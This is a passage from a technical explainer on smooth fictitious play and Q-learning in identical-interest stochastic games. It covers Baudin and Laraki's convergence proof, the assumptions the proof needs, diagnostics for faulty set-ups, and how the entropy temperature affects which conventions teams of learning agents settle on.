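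Different starting estimates can temporarily give the agents different incentives. Suppose agent 1 starts with 0.5 for state 1 and 0.2 for state 2, and agent 2 starts with the two numbers swapped. In state 1, agent 2 values a mismatch at 0.315 and both choosing B at 0.294, because a mismatch makes state 2 more likely and agent 2 has a higher estimate for that state. If its partner always chose B, agent 2 would prefer A. Agent 1 values the same outcomes at 0.315 and 0.456, so it would prefer to match. If the agents' estimates differed by the same amount in every state, their incentives would still be the same, just as they would if their rewards differed by a constant.

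Baudin and Laraki's proof for the smooth rule assumes that the agents start with equal estimates, an assumption the proof for the rule without smoothing does not make. The 2023 slides list different starting estimates and different update steps as future work. Agents that start with equal estimates may still come to differ slightly early on because their reward noise differs, but this gap fades as the averages settle.

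### Why separate Q-learners don't have this guarantee

Many teams use ordinary Q-learning instead, with each agent treating the others as part of the environment. The agent keeps a value $Q(s,a^i)$ for each state and each of its own actions. After it receives reward $R$ and sees the next state $s'$, it updates only the value of the action it took:

$$Q(s,a^i)\leftarrow Q(s,a^i)+\alpha\left[(1-\gamma)R+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b)-Q(s,a^i)\right],$$

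where α is the step size. In the two-state game, each agent needs only four numbers and never has to see its partner's actions. Q-learners often choose actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q/\tau)$, the same formula as the logit response. An auditor who finds that formula in the code should therefore check whether auxiliary payoffs or Q-values go into it.

If the other agents keep their strategies fixed, Q-learning finds the best reply to them, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. When all the agents learn at once, Arslan and Yüksel see "no reason to expect convergence" in general. Like Garrido-Merchán, they explain that treating the other agents as part of the environment is exact only if those agents are stationary, and learning agents are not.

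Smooth fictitious play also treats partners as if they were stationary, but it stores facts about the environment separately from beliefs about the partner, while Q-learning mixes them. Suppose a Q-learner in state 1 values A at 0.4055 and B at 0.3855, as in the worked step. It chooses A, its partner chooses B, the reward is 0, and the next state is state 2, whose best value is 0.2. With α = 0.1, the value of A falls to 0.383, below that of B, so one mismatch reverses the agent's preference. With a smaller step size, this would take several mismatches. An agent using smooth fictitious play would lower its estimate of how often its partner plays A from 0.5 to 0.490 and leave its estimate for A/A unchanged. Ignoring the small change in continuation payoffs, it would value A at 0.404 and B at 0.387, so it would still prefer A.

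The maximum in the Q-learning update can also make the agents' estimates differ even when their rewards are identical. Baudin and Laraki noted this problem when they considered a rule that moves the continuation payoffs towards the best reply's payoff instead of the payoff of average play. Suppose that in state 1 agent 1 has chosen A half the time and agent 2 has chosen it 90% of the time. With the auxiliary payoffs above, agent 1's best reply is worth 0.478 and agent 2's is worth 0.406, so they would update towards different numbers. Average play is worth 0.4035 to both.

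Q-learning can still converge in a team. Arslan and Yüksel report that it does so in one-state games for two players with the same payoff, where researchers have linked its long-run behaviour to that of smooth fictitious play. It lacks a general convergence result for teams with several states. The clearest failures come from games where the players' interests conflict. In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) studied two Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Raising the discount factor turned a stable outcome into lasting oscillations. In other settings the agents seemed to have settled on cooperation for a long time but later stopped cooperating, so a long stretch of steady play is weak evidence that Q-learners have converged.

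Some modified forms of Q-learning have guarantees for teams. In Arslan and Yüksel's version, all agents keep their strategies nearly fixed for long phases, so that each can learn a good reply to the others. At the end of a phase, an agent that could do better switches with some probability and otherwise keeps its old strategy, so the agents don't always switch together. If the phases are long enough, the team ends up at an equilibrium with probability close to 1. In *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (Donmez, Unlu and Sayin, 2023), agents observe joint actions and keep a value for each one, but they respond to the others' latest actions in the current state instead of their long-run frequencies. A team that uses either method needs to rely on that method's own theorem, not on Baudin and Laraki's.

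### Signs of a faulty set-up

An auditor can find some faults by comparing the agents' stored numbers. All agents see the same actions, so their copies of the frequencies should be identical. If they aren't, at least one agent has missed an observation or has a bug. The continuation payoffs should also agree, apart from reward noise. A gap that doesn't shrink suggests that the agents have different rewards, temperatures or discount factors.

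A state that the team never visits is harder to notice. Suppose a bug always sends the game back to state 1. The frequencies for state 2 stay at their starting values, but its continuation payoff keeps changing because the agents recompute it at every step. A chart of that payoff could make it look as if the agents were learning about state 2, even though they are still relying entirely on their initial guesses about that state. Checking the visit counts would reveal the problem.

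The theorem rules this out by requiring an ergodic game. Baudin and Laraki require that, after some fixed number of steps, every state is possible from every other, whatever the agents did in between. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026) makes the stronger assumption that every state is possible on the next step, for a rule in which agents don't observe each other's actions. The two-state game meets both conditions. If a game isn't ergodic but the designers have a simulator, they may be able to choose actions in all states at every step. Baudin and Laraki proved that this version of the rule, without smoothing, converges in identical-interest games even when they aren't ergodic.

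Joint actions that the team never tries cause a similar problem. Their count $N(s,a)$ is zero, so the formulas for the estimates divide by zero and the program has to use a starting value instead. In theory this is temporary, since the logit response gives every action a positive probability, but it can last a very long time. Suppose both agents have always chosen B in state 1, and the auxiliary payoffs are those from the worked step. At τ = 0.1, each agent chooses A on about one visit in five, and both choose it together on about one visit in 26. At τ = 0.01, each chooses A about once in 1.3 million visits, and they choose it together about once in 1.8 trillion. If the program assumes a reward of 0 for anything the team hasn't tried, the agents will in practice never find out that A/A gives a reward of 1. Designers can avoid this by having the team play every joint action several times in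 each state before learning begins, and using the results as the starting estimates of rewards and transitions.

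## Why the rule converges, and to what

The convergence theorem for teams, from Baudin and Laraki, has the following exact form. Take an ergodic identical-interest stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions and a discount factor below 1. Let every player follow smooth fictitious play, either knowing the rewards and transitions in advance or using the model-free version. Then, with probability 1:

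- the frequencies of the agents' past actions in each state converge to the set of regularised stationary equilibria;
- the continuation payoffs converge to the payoffs of the equilibria that the frequencies approach.

A regularised equilibrium is an equilibrium of the game with the entropy bonus added to the rewards. In terms of the numbers the agents store, it satisfies two conditions for every agent $i$ and state $s$:

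$$x_s^i=\text{logit response to }x_s^{-i}\text{ given }u,\qquad u_s=f_{s,u}(x_s)+\tau H(x_s).$$

At an equilibrium, each agent's frequencies match what it would now choose, and each continuation payoff matches its update target. An auditor can check both conditions directly. The team in the earlier worked step was still far from an equilibrium, mostly because its continuation payoff for state 2 was 0.2 while the target was 0.514.

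### What "to the set" means

The frequencies might keep drifting among several equilibria, since the theorem doesn't guarantee that they approach a particular one. Baudin and Laraki point out that these equilibria must then all have the same payoff from every state.

With one state and τ = 0.1, the A/B game has three regularised equilibria, in which each agent chooses A with probability 0.99995, 0.331 or 0.0026. Their payoffs, including the entropy bonus, are about 1.00, 0.51 and 0.60. Because these payoffs differ, play cannot keep returning to more than one of the equilibria.

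A team can't keep switching between separate conventions forever, even if their payoffs are equal. One more visit to a state changes its action frequencies by at most $1/N_s$, where $N_s$ is the number of visits so far. After many visits, the team could move between conventions only in small steps, so it would have to pass through a region that contains no equilibria. It can't keep doing this, because the frequencies eventually stay close to equilibria. The frequencies can therefore drift forever only along a connected set of equilibria with equal payoffs.

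Without the entropy term, such stretches are easy to construct. If action B comes in two versions with identical consequences, any split of probability between them is equally good. The logit response gives both versions the same probability, so the entropy term removes this source of drift.

### A smooth version of the process

The proof replaces the jumpy, random process with a smooth one that has no randomness. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe the same approach for games with one state. For stochastic games, Baudin and Laraki use

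$$\dot u_s=\beta\left(\Gamma_s-u_s\right),\qquad \dot x_s^i=\rho_s\left(\text{logit response}^i-x_s^i\right),$$

where a dot means rate of change, $\Gamma_s=f_{s,u}(x_s)+\tau H(x_s)$ is the target for the continuation payoff, and $\rho_s$ reflects how often the team visits state $s$. In an ergodic game, $\rho_s$ never falls below some positive level.

Time in this version grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, because the $n$th update has a weight of about $1/n$. The same amount of this time passes between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

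Three things can change the target $\Gamma_s$.

Each agent's frequencies move towards the response that maximises the auxiliary payoff plus the entropy bonus, given the others' frequencies. This sum is concave in the agent's own probabilities, so any movement towards its maximum raises it. Because the agents share the payoff, every agent's movement raises the same target. In the worked step, if both agents went from choosing A 50% of the time to 55%, the target in state 1 would rise from 0.534 to 0.536.

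**The continuation payoffs move.** The target includes γ times the expected continuation payoff of the next state, so it falls if those payoffs fall.

In the model-free version, the target also shifts as the agents correct their estimates of the game's rewards and transitions. Because the agents keep trying every joint action, the errors in these estimates shrink exponentially in the smooth version and can lower the target by only a finite total amount.

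The target therefore tends to rise, and apart from estimation errors it can fall only if some continuation payoff is falling.

### Why the continuation payoffs settle

Let $g$ be the smallest value of $\Gamma_s-u_s$ across all states. If $g$ is zero or positive, every continuation payoff is at or below its target, so none is falling. This holds in the worked step, where the gaps are 0.034 and 0.314. If the agents also knew the rewards and transitions, the smooth version would never lower a continuation payoff after that point.

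The harder case is an over-optimistic start. Suppose both continuation payoffs start at 3, more than the team could earn even with its bonuses, and both agents choose A half the time. The targets are 2.879 and 2.859, so the gap between target and continuation payoff is most negative in state 2, at −0.141. With β = 1, the continuation payoff of state 2 falls at a rate of 0.141, and the other falls more slowly. These falling payoffs can lower the target for state 2 at a rate of at most 0.9 × 0.141 = 0.127. The continuation payoff is falling faster than its target, so the gap closes at a rate of at least 0.014.

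Leaving out estimation errors, the general inequality is

$$\dot g\ge-(1-\gamma)\beta g,\qquad\text{so}\qquad g(t)\ge-|g(0)|\,e^{-(1-\gamma)\beta t}.$$

A continuation payoff falls at a rate of at most $\beta|g|$ when $g$ is negative. Integrating this rate over all time gives a total fall of at most $|g(0)|/(1-\gamma)$, or 1.41 in the example, so neither payoff can drop below about 1.59. An integrable lower bound on the gap means that even if the gap stays negative forever, it can lower the payoffs by only a finite amount.

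The same calculation shows that how far the continuation payoffs can still fall shrinks to zero as the starting time gets later. Since they are also bounded above, they can't keep oscillating, so each one converges. The targets converge by the same reasoning. Each continuation payoff must have the same limit as its target, because otherwise it would keep moving at a nearly constant rate and eventually leave its bounds.

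The agents' behaviour settles at an equilibrium. The targets can rise only by a finite amount, so the gains from the agents' movements must add up to a finite total. Because the gains change smoothly, they cannot keep spiking briefly forever, so they go to zero. With the entropy bonus, each agent has exactly one best response, and the gains are zero only when every agent's frequencies equal that response. In the limit, the strategies are therefore best responses in every auxiliary game, and the continuation payoffs match them. By the principle that Shapley and Fink used, such strategies form an equilibrium of the whole stochastic game.

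This resembles Monderer and Shapley's argument for one state, where the common payoff can only rise by a finite amount. Several states make the argument harder because the payoff the agents are increasing includes estimates that may be too high.

### Getting back to discrete steps

Real agents draw their actions at random, so each step moves a frequency towards 1 or 0 and matches the smooth version only on average.

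Stochastic approximation theory connects the real process to its smooth version. It relies on two properties of the weights $1/n$. Their sum is infinite, so a steady pull can move the frequencies any distance, however late it begins. The sum of their squares is finite, so the random errors die out. For example, all the randomness in the draws from the 10,000th visit to a state onwards contributes a standard deviation of at most about 0.005 to a frequency. Over any fixed stretch of logarithmic time, the real process therefore follows some solution of the smooth version more and more closely.

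Closeness over fixed stretches isn't enough, since small errors might accumulate over infinitely many of them. Baudin and Laraki therefore study the set of points to which the process keeps returning. The theory guarantees that a path leads from any point in this set back to itself, following solutions of the smooth version for long stretches with arbitrarily small jumps in between.

Suppose the smallest gap anywhere in this set is $-\epsilon$, with $\epsilon > 0$, and start a path at a point that has this gap. Let the jumps be small enough to change the gap by at most $\epsilon/2$, and the stretches long enough to shrink a negative gap to a quarter of its size. The smallest gap is then at least $-1.5\epsilon$ when the first stretch begins and at least $-0.375\epsilon$ when it ends. After another jump, it is at least $-0.875\epsilon$, and it never gets back to $-\epsilon$. The path can't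 return to its starting point, so no such point exists. With no negative gaps left, the targets can only rise, and the process can keep returning only to the equilibria.

The agents update different states at different times, and their actions influence which state comes next. An earlier theorem by Steven Perkins and David Leslie handled components that update at separate random times. Baudin and Laraki extended it to components whose updates are linked, as when every continuation payoff changes at each step but action frequencies change only in the visited state.

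### Where the proof came from

The first results for stochastic games covered the zero-sum case, in which two players have opposite rewards. In 2020, Leslie, Perkins and Xu proved that a continuous-time version of the process converges in these games. In *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games* (2020), Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar proved that a related discrete-time rule converges, and named identical-interest games as a direction for future work.

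The methods used for zero-sum games didn't transfer directly to shared-reward games. In a zero-sum one-shot game, all equilibria give a player the same payoff, called the value of the game. If no continuation payoff changes by more than $c$, the value of an auxiliary game changes by at most $\gamma c$. Replacing every continuation payoff by the value of its auxiliary game is therefore a contraction, an operation that brings any two sets of estimates closer together. Repeating it converges to the same estimates from any starting point.

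A team's auxiliary game has no unique equilibrium value. With the continuation payoffs from the worked step, and without the entropy bonus, the auxiliary game in state 1 has equilibria worth 0.496, 0.456 and 0.394. A slight change in the estimates could move the agents from one equilibrium to another, changing the payoff by far more than the estimates changed. The update would be a contraction if the agents always played the best of the three, as a central planner would, but independent learners have no way to ensure that they do. Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2022), in *Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller*, say they needed a different technique for teams because the equilibrium values are not unique.

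For zero-sum games, the smooth rule's guarantee has an error proportional to β, because changes in the continuation payoffs disturb the balance between the opponents. A designer would have to make β small to get close to an equilibrium. For teams, the theorem holds without this error for any constant β, because rising continuation payoffs raise the targets too.

Baudin and Laraki first proved convergence for teams with exact best responses, working directly in discrete time. They showed that when the continuation payoffs are plain averages, step $n$ can lower one of them by at most a constant times $n^{-(1+(1-\gamma)/2)}$. With γ = 0.9, the exponent is 1.05 and these bounds sum to about 20.6 times the constant, whereas with an exponent of 1 the sum would be infinite.

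Their result for players with different starting estimates does use a contraction, but on the disagreement between agents. Both agents average over the same frequencies, so their targets differ only by γ times the expected difference in their continuation payoffs. If the earlier pair of agents with swapped estimates, 0.5 and 0.2 against 0.2 and 0.5, both choose A half the time, the next state is state 1 with probability 0.65. Their targets then differ by only 0.9 × (0.65 × 0.3 − 0.35 × 0.3) = 0.081 in each state, while their estimates differ by 0.3. The disagreement fades whatever the agents do, and after that the ordinary argument applies. A common entropy bonus would cancel out of this difference, so the smooth rule probably also converges from different starting estimates, even though its proof assumes equal ones.

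### When agents keep separate continuation payoffs

That argument depends on both agents using average play as their target. If each agent instead uses the payoff of its own best reply, as in Q-learning, their estimates can become different during learning, even if they start equal. The auxiliary games are then no longer identical-interest games, so an agent's improvement still raises its own auxiliary payoff but may lower the other's.

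Sayin and colleagues nevertheless consider separate estimates more natural. Baudin and Laraki's update requires an agent to treat itself as if it played a fixed random strategy, although it chooses a new response each time. Giving the agents a common starting value also requires some coordination. With separate estimates, the same rule can work for both teams and opponents, without the agents knowing which kind of game they are in.

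Their proof for teams covers games with a single controller, meaning that one agent's action alone determines the chances of each next state. Suppose agent 1 is the controller. The agents' auxiliary payoffs can differ only in what they expect from the future, and the future depends only on the current state and agent 1's action:

$$Q^2(s,a^1,a^2)-Q^1(s,a^1,a^2)=D(s,a^1).$$

$D$ is the same for all of agent 2's actions, so it cancels when agent 2 compares them. Agent 2 therefore chooses exactly as it would with agent 1's estimates.

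In the original two-state game, agent 2 with the swapped estimates preferred to mismatch a partner who always chose B. If only agent 1's action affected the next state, agent 2 would value matching on B at 0.06 more than a mismatch, whatever it believed about the two states. The disagreement would still exist, but it would not affect agent 2's behaviour.

The same cancellation allows the agents' rewards to differ in some ways. Sayin and colleagues extended the result to games in which, whenever an agent other than the controller changes its action, its reward and the controller's change by the same amount. The earlier bonus for time spent in state 2 meets this condition, and it does no harm if agent 1 is the controller, because agent 2 can't influence how long the team stays there.

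This theorem assumes exact best responses, known transitions and updates to every state at each step, so it describes a computation more than agents learning as they play. In *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games*, Sayin (2022) proved convergence for a smooth rule that agents can follow during play. The controller may differ from state to state, the players may have different discount factors, and their rewards may be identical in some states and opposed in others. The players divide time into epochs, with one step in the first, two in the second and so on, so the 100th epoch ends at step 5,050. They treat each epoch as a game with a fixed end, so this rule differs from smooth fictitious play run without epochs.

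Zhang, Sayın and Ozdaglar (2024), in *(Smooth) Fictitious-play in identical-interest stochastic games with independent continuation-payoff estimates*, combined separate estimates with the smooth response for teams. They proved convergence in single-controller games and in symmetric games, where the agents are interchangeable. They also studied particular step sizes for which they could work out how quickly the auxiliary games return to being nearly identical-interest. The continuation update is therefore one of the most important lines of code for an auditor to read. If it uses average play, Baudin and Laraki's theorem is the relevant one, but if it uses each agent's best reply, the auditor has to check whether a single agent controls the transitions, whether the game is symmetric, or whether the step sizes are among those that Zhang and colleagues allow.

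### What goes wrong without each assumption

| Assumption | Its role in the proof | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal expected rewards | Every agent's improvement raises the same target | Gains for one agent are losses for another, and play can cycle forever, as in Shapley's 1964 game |
| Every agent follows the rule | All the agents' movements raise the target | One agent can lower the target faster than the others raise it |
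| A common discount factor below 1 | Negative gaps close at a rate of at least (1−γ)β | With γ = 1 nothing forces them to close; with different factors the agents value the future differently |
| The same entropy bonus and starting estimates | The agents have the same continuation payoffs | The auxiliary games may stop being identical-interest games |
| Positive temperature, if the game is unknown | The agents keep sampling every joint action | Wrong estimates of untried actions may never improve |
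| Reward noise with zero mean and bounded variance | Average rewards approach their true values | With biased noise, the agents learn a different game |
| An ergodic game | The agents keep updating every state | Behaviour in some states stays wherever it was when the visits stopped |
| Update weights that shrink like 1/n | Random errors die out but the pull towards equilibrium doesn't | Beliefs keep fluctuating or freeze too early |

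The loss of ergodicity is most serious when a mistake is irreversible. Suppose any mismatch in state 1 sends the team to state 2 for good. If the agents begin by choosing each action with equal probability, they have a 50% chance of mismatching on the first step. After that mismatch, they can never earn more than 0.5 per step, although matching on A in state 1 would have earned them 1. Their behaviour in state 2 can still converge, but their frequencies for state 1 are based on a single visit. A positive temperature doesn't help, since no action leads back to state 1.

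Programmers often break the last assumption by using a fixed learning rate. If an agent chooses A exactly half the time and its partner updates the estimated frequency with a fixed weight of 0.1, the estimate fluctuates forever with a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the weights instead shrink too quickly, the estimates settle too early. With weights of $1/n^2$, all the visits after the tenth can together move an estimate by less than 0.1, so the first few visits largely determine its value.

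### What the theorem does not give

The theorem doesn't bound how long convergence takes, and Baudin and Laraki note that the speed is an open question even for the continuous-time process in one-state potential games. The proof suggests that any bound derived from it would be weak. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, shrinking a negative gap to a quarter of its size takes a millionfold increase in the number of steps. Baudin and Laraki contrast this with results for independent policy gradient methods, which have explicit bounds and don't require agents to see one another's actions. Those results assume that the game has some chance of stopping at every step, and they guarantee only that the agents come close to an equilibrium at some point within the bound, not that they stay there.

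The theorem concerns averages over the whole past, and Baudin and Laraki list convergence of the latest strategies as a further question. With exact best responses, current play can differ greatly from these averages, as it did for the two agents who mismatched forever while their frequencies looked like an equilibrium. Under the smooth rule, the logit response changes continuously with the frequencies and continuation payoffs, so once these are close to an equilibrium, the probabilities the agents currently use must be close to it too. Individual actions remain random, and at any finite time the current probabilities may still be some way from the long-run frequencies.

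Baudin and Laraki write that the continuation payoffs converge to the "optimal" payoff of the limiting equilibria, and that the rule converges "globally". Here, "optimal" means that no agent could do better by changing its strategy alone, with the entropy bonus included, and "globally" means that convergence doesn't depend on starting near an equilibrium. With a single agent, this amounts to finding the best strategy for the regularised problem. With two or more, the theorem also allows the team to settle on B/B, so it doesn't guarantee a joint optimum.

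## Setting the strength of the entropy term

The convergence theorem holds at every positive temperature, so it doesn't help designers choose one, but the choice can greatly affect the team's reward. In the two-state A/B game with γ = 0.9, a team that learns at τ = 0.01 can settle on always choosing A and earn 0.91 from state 1, which matches the joint optimum to two decimal places. At τ = 0.1, the only regularised equilibrium has each agent choosing A 59% of the time in state 1 and 53% in state 2. The team then earns 0.37, barely more than the 0.34 it would get by choosing uniformly at random.

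### What the entropy term buys

The entropy term keeps agents exploring, and the temperature τ controls how much. If the payoffs of two actions differ by 1, an agent picks the worse one 12% of the time at τ = 0.5, 0.7% of the time at τ = 0.2, and on average once in 485 million rounds at τ = 0.05. Exploration drops quickly once τ is small compared with the differences in payoff.

The entropy term also gives each agent exactly one response to any set of beliefs, and that response changes gradually as the beliefs change. In the one-state A/B game, an exact best response jumps from B to A when the partner's frequency of A passes 37.5%. At τ = 0.1, an agent chooses A with probability 0.40 when that frequency is 35% and 0.60 when it is 40%.

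The drawback of the entropy term is that agents keep making random errors after they have nothing left to learn. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced an equilibrium concept that includes such errors. Players in a quantal response equilibrium choose strategies according to their relative expected payoffs, and assume that everyone else does the same. With Shannon entropy, the regularised equilibria of smooth fictitious play are the logit version of this concept. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the concept to data from experiments with human players and had to estimate their error rates, whereas the designer of a learning team chooses the error rate.

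### The cost when there are several states

The auxiliary payoff multiplies the current reward by 1−γ, but the learning rule adds the entropy term at full weight. At an equilibrium $x$, each continuation payoff equals its target, so

$$u_s=(1-\gamma)\left[r_s(x_s)+\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}H(x_s)\right]+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,x_s)\,u_{s'}.$$

This is the equation for the normalised discounted value of a game whose reward at every step is $r+\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}H$. The effective weight on entropy is therefore $w=\tau/(1-\gamma)$, which is ten times τ when γ = 0.9 and a hundred times τ when γ = 0.99.

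Baudin and Laraki define regularised equilibria as the equilibria of the game with rewards $r+\tau H$, but their algorithm leads to the equilibria of the game with rewards $r+wH$. The theorem still holds once the weight is relabelled, but a designer who wants the weight in the definition has to program a temperature of τ(1−γ). The one-state game confirms this, since with γ = 0.9 a programmed temperature of 0.01 produces the same behaviour as τ = 0.1 does with full-size rewards.

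The effective weight also limits how far a regularised equilibrium can be from an exact one. Let $R(x)$ be the team's normalised discounted reward and $E(x)$ the normalised discounted sum of all the agents' entropies. If one agent deviates and the strategies become $y$, the total with the bonus cannot rise, so $R(y)+wE(y)\le R(x)+wE(x)$. Each agent's entropy lies between 0 and the logarithm of its number of actions $|A^i|$, which gives

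$$R(y)-R(x)\le w\left[E(x)-E(y)\right]\le\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}\sum_i\log|A^i|.$$

The left-hand side is what the deviating agent gains, so the right-hand side is an upper bound on the Nash gap. The sum covers every agent because a deviation can take the team to states where the others randomise less. With only one state, the others' entropies cancel, so the deviating agent's own logarithm is enough.

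For two agents with two actions each, the bound on the Nash gap is 1.386w. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 therefore requires τ to be at most 0.0036 at γ = 0.9, or 0.00036 at γ = 0.99. But at τ = 0.0036, an agent in a team that had settled on always choosing B would try A only about once in 160 million visits to state 1. Designers who need a gap this small therefore need to test every joint action at the start.

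The bound is usually loose. At τ = 0.1 in the two-state game it is 1.39, while the actual gap is 0.12. Even with this small gap, the team earns 0.54 less than the joint optimum. The gap is small because one agent that switched to always choosing A would gain little while its partner still chose almost at random.

The agents' own estimates don't show this loss because they include the entropy bonus. At the same equilibrium, the continuation payoff for state 1 is 1.74, but only 0.37 of that is reward. Garrido-Merchán gives a single-agent example with three actions worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 reduces the reported value from 1.680 to 1.0007, even though the agent chooses the best action 99.3% of the time instead of 50.6%. An auditor should therefore calculate both the team's performance and its Nash gap from the rewards alone.

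### How a convention disappears

In the one-state A/B game with full-size rewards, if the partner chooses A with probability $p$, A is worth $p$ and B is worth $0.6(1-p)$. Both agents choose A with the same probability at any equilibrium of this game, so the equilibria are the solutions of

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(1.6p-0.6)/\tau\right)}.$$

This equation has no simple solution for $p$, but *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) solves equations of this type for the temperature instead:

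$$\tau=\frac{1.6p-0.6}{\log\left(p/(1-p)\right)}.$$

The formula gives the temperature at which a given value of $p$ is an equilibrium. For $p$ below 0.375, on the inferior convention's side, this temperature is 0.200 at $p$ = 0.10, reaches its maximum of 0.2076 at $p$ = 0.154, and falls to 0.202 at $p$ = 0.20. Above 0.2076, there is no equilibrium in which the agents mostly choose B.

| τ | Probability of A | Team's expected reward | Nash gap | Bound on the gap |
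|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 1.00 | 0.00005 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.0026 | 0.60 | 0.002 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 0.044 | 0.28 |
| 0.21 | 0.991 | 0.98 | 0.009 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.791 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.582 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 1.39 |

The table leaves out a third equilibrium, which exists at τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.2 but is unstable. If the frequencies drift slightly away from it, the agents' responses push them further. At τ = 0.1 both conventions are stable. As the temperature rises, the inferior convention and the unstable equilibrium move towards each other, meet at $p$ = 0.154 and vanish. This is a saddle-node bifurcation.

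A small change in temperature can therefore have a large effect. A team stuck on B earns 0.50 at τ = 0.2, but at τ = 0.21 it can no longer stay there and ends up earning 0.98. Raising the temperature further only adds errors, and the reward falls to 0.65 by τ = 0.5.

These thresholds depend on the game. Doubling all the rewards doubles them, so a temperature can be interpreted only relative to the reward scale. The number of actions matters too. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) considers games in which each of $p$ players has $N$ actions. The payoff differences between actions shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N^{p-1}}$ as the game grows, so the paper rescales the exploration rate by the same factor to compare games of different sizes. In a two-player game, going from 2 actions to 200 would mean lowering the temperature by a factor of ten.

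### Which convention survives

Raising the temperature until only one equilibrium is left, and then lowering it again, works in the A/B game only because A is also the better choice against a partner who picks at random. At a high temperature, every partner picks roughly at random.

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, analysed the procedure for a smooth form of Q-learning whose resting points are also quantal response equilibria. In two-player coordination games with two actions, they found that if both players prefer the same convention, enough exploration by even one of them leads both to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the convention whose action does better against a partner who picks each action half the time, which may not be the convention with the higher payoff. In the Stag Hunt they simulated, two players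 who both hunt stag get 3 each, and two who both hunt hare get 1.5 each. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 2. Against a partner who picks each action half the time, hare earns 1.75 on average and stag earns 1.5, so a period of exploration moved the players permanently from 3 each to 1.5 each.

The Stag Hunt is not an identical-interest game. When two agents with two actions share a reward, the better convention is always risk-dominant, because an agent loses more reward by deviating alone from it than from the worse one. This can fail with three actions. Suppose action B in the A/B game comes in two versions, and the team gets 0.6 whenever both agents choose a version of B, even if the versions differ. Against a partner who picks all three actions equally often, A is worth 0.33 and each version of B 0.40. The convention of choosing A now disappears at about τ =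 0.34, while the agents' tendency to choose B gets stronger as the temperature falls. If designers raised the temperature above 0.34 and slowly lowered it again, a team that had settled on A would go from earning 1 to earning 0.6.

The loss can be much larger. With 100 versions of B that each give a reward of 0.02, the same procedure lowers the team's reward from 1 to 0.02. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that both the gain and the loss from exploration can be arbitrarily large in potential games, and this example shows that the loss can be just as extreme when the agents share a reward. It also shows that the outcome can depend on how the designers divide behaviour into actions, since adding redundant versions of B doesn't change what the team can achieve.

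Raising the temperature can still be worth trying. In a potential game with ten actions per player and random payoffs, Leonardos and Piliouras started the learners near each of the 100 joint actions. The runs settled on different equilibria at first, but after exploration rose and fell once, they all reached the same one, which happened to be the best. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010) describes a similar effect, in which both players end up better off after a slow change in how rationally they behave and a return to the original settings. A designer should compare the team's reward before and after such a cycle, and save the earlier strategies in case the reward falls.

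### Enough entropy for a single equilibrium

Any finite game has a single equilibrium at a high enough temperature, because the logit response becomes less sensitive to other agents' behaviour as τ rises. In the A/B game, a small change in the partner's probability of A changes the agent's own probability of A by at most 0.4/τ times that amount. Above τ = 0.4, the response is always smaller than the change that caused it, so two different equilibria cannot exist. This threshold is conservative, because the second convention has already disappeared at τ = 0.208.

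*Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) reports the same pattern for Q-learners with equal exploration rates: games with several Nash equilibria have only one globally stable outcome above a critical rate, and games with one Nash equilibrium have a single stable outcome at every positive rate. But *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) finds that games with a unique Nash equilibrium, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, can have several logit equilibria at positive temperatures, so more randomness doesn't always mean fewer equilibria. For two players with two actions, both results can hold only if the players' temperatures differ in the 2023 paper's examples.

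The convergence theorem for teams can still hold when agents have different temperatures. Baudin and Laraki require the bonus to be common to all agents. A sum that gives one agent's entropy twice the weight of another's meets this requirement if every agent uses the same sum in its continuation payoffs.

A single equilibrium can also make learning fast. *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that repeatedly shift probability towards better actions and can evaluate their current strategies exactly. It proves that, with one state and rewards between 0 and 1, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step if τ is more than twice the number of actions summed over the agents. The distance is the most any agent could gain by changing its strategy alone, with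 the entropy bonus included. The inequality in the proof also implies that the equilibrium is unique. The result holds whether or not the agents share a reward.

The theorem requires a very high temperature. For two agents with two actions each, τ must be above 8. At that temperature, agents in the A/B game choose A 50.7% of the time and earn 0.40, the same as if they tossed a coin. In experiments, Sun and colleagues generated random rewards for three agents with 3, 4 and 5 actions, for which the theorem requires τ above 24, and found the same fast convergence with τ at only about 0.1. With little or no regularisation, the agents failed to converge. The pattern was similar in a random game with five states, a case the proof doesn't cover.

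Those agents had unrelated rewards, so they needed the entropy term to converge at all. A team that uses smooth fictitious play converges at any positive temperature, though it may converge slowly at a low one. A higher temperature can therefore help a team converge faster and eliminate inferior conventions, but it also causes more errors.

### Lowering the temperature over time

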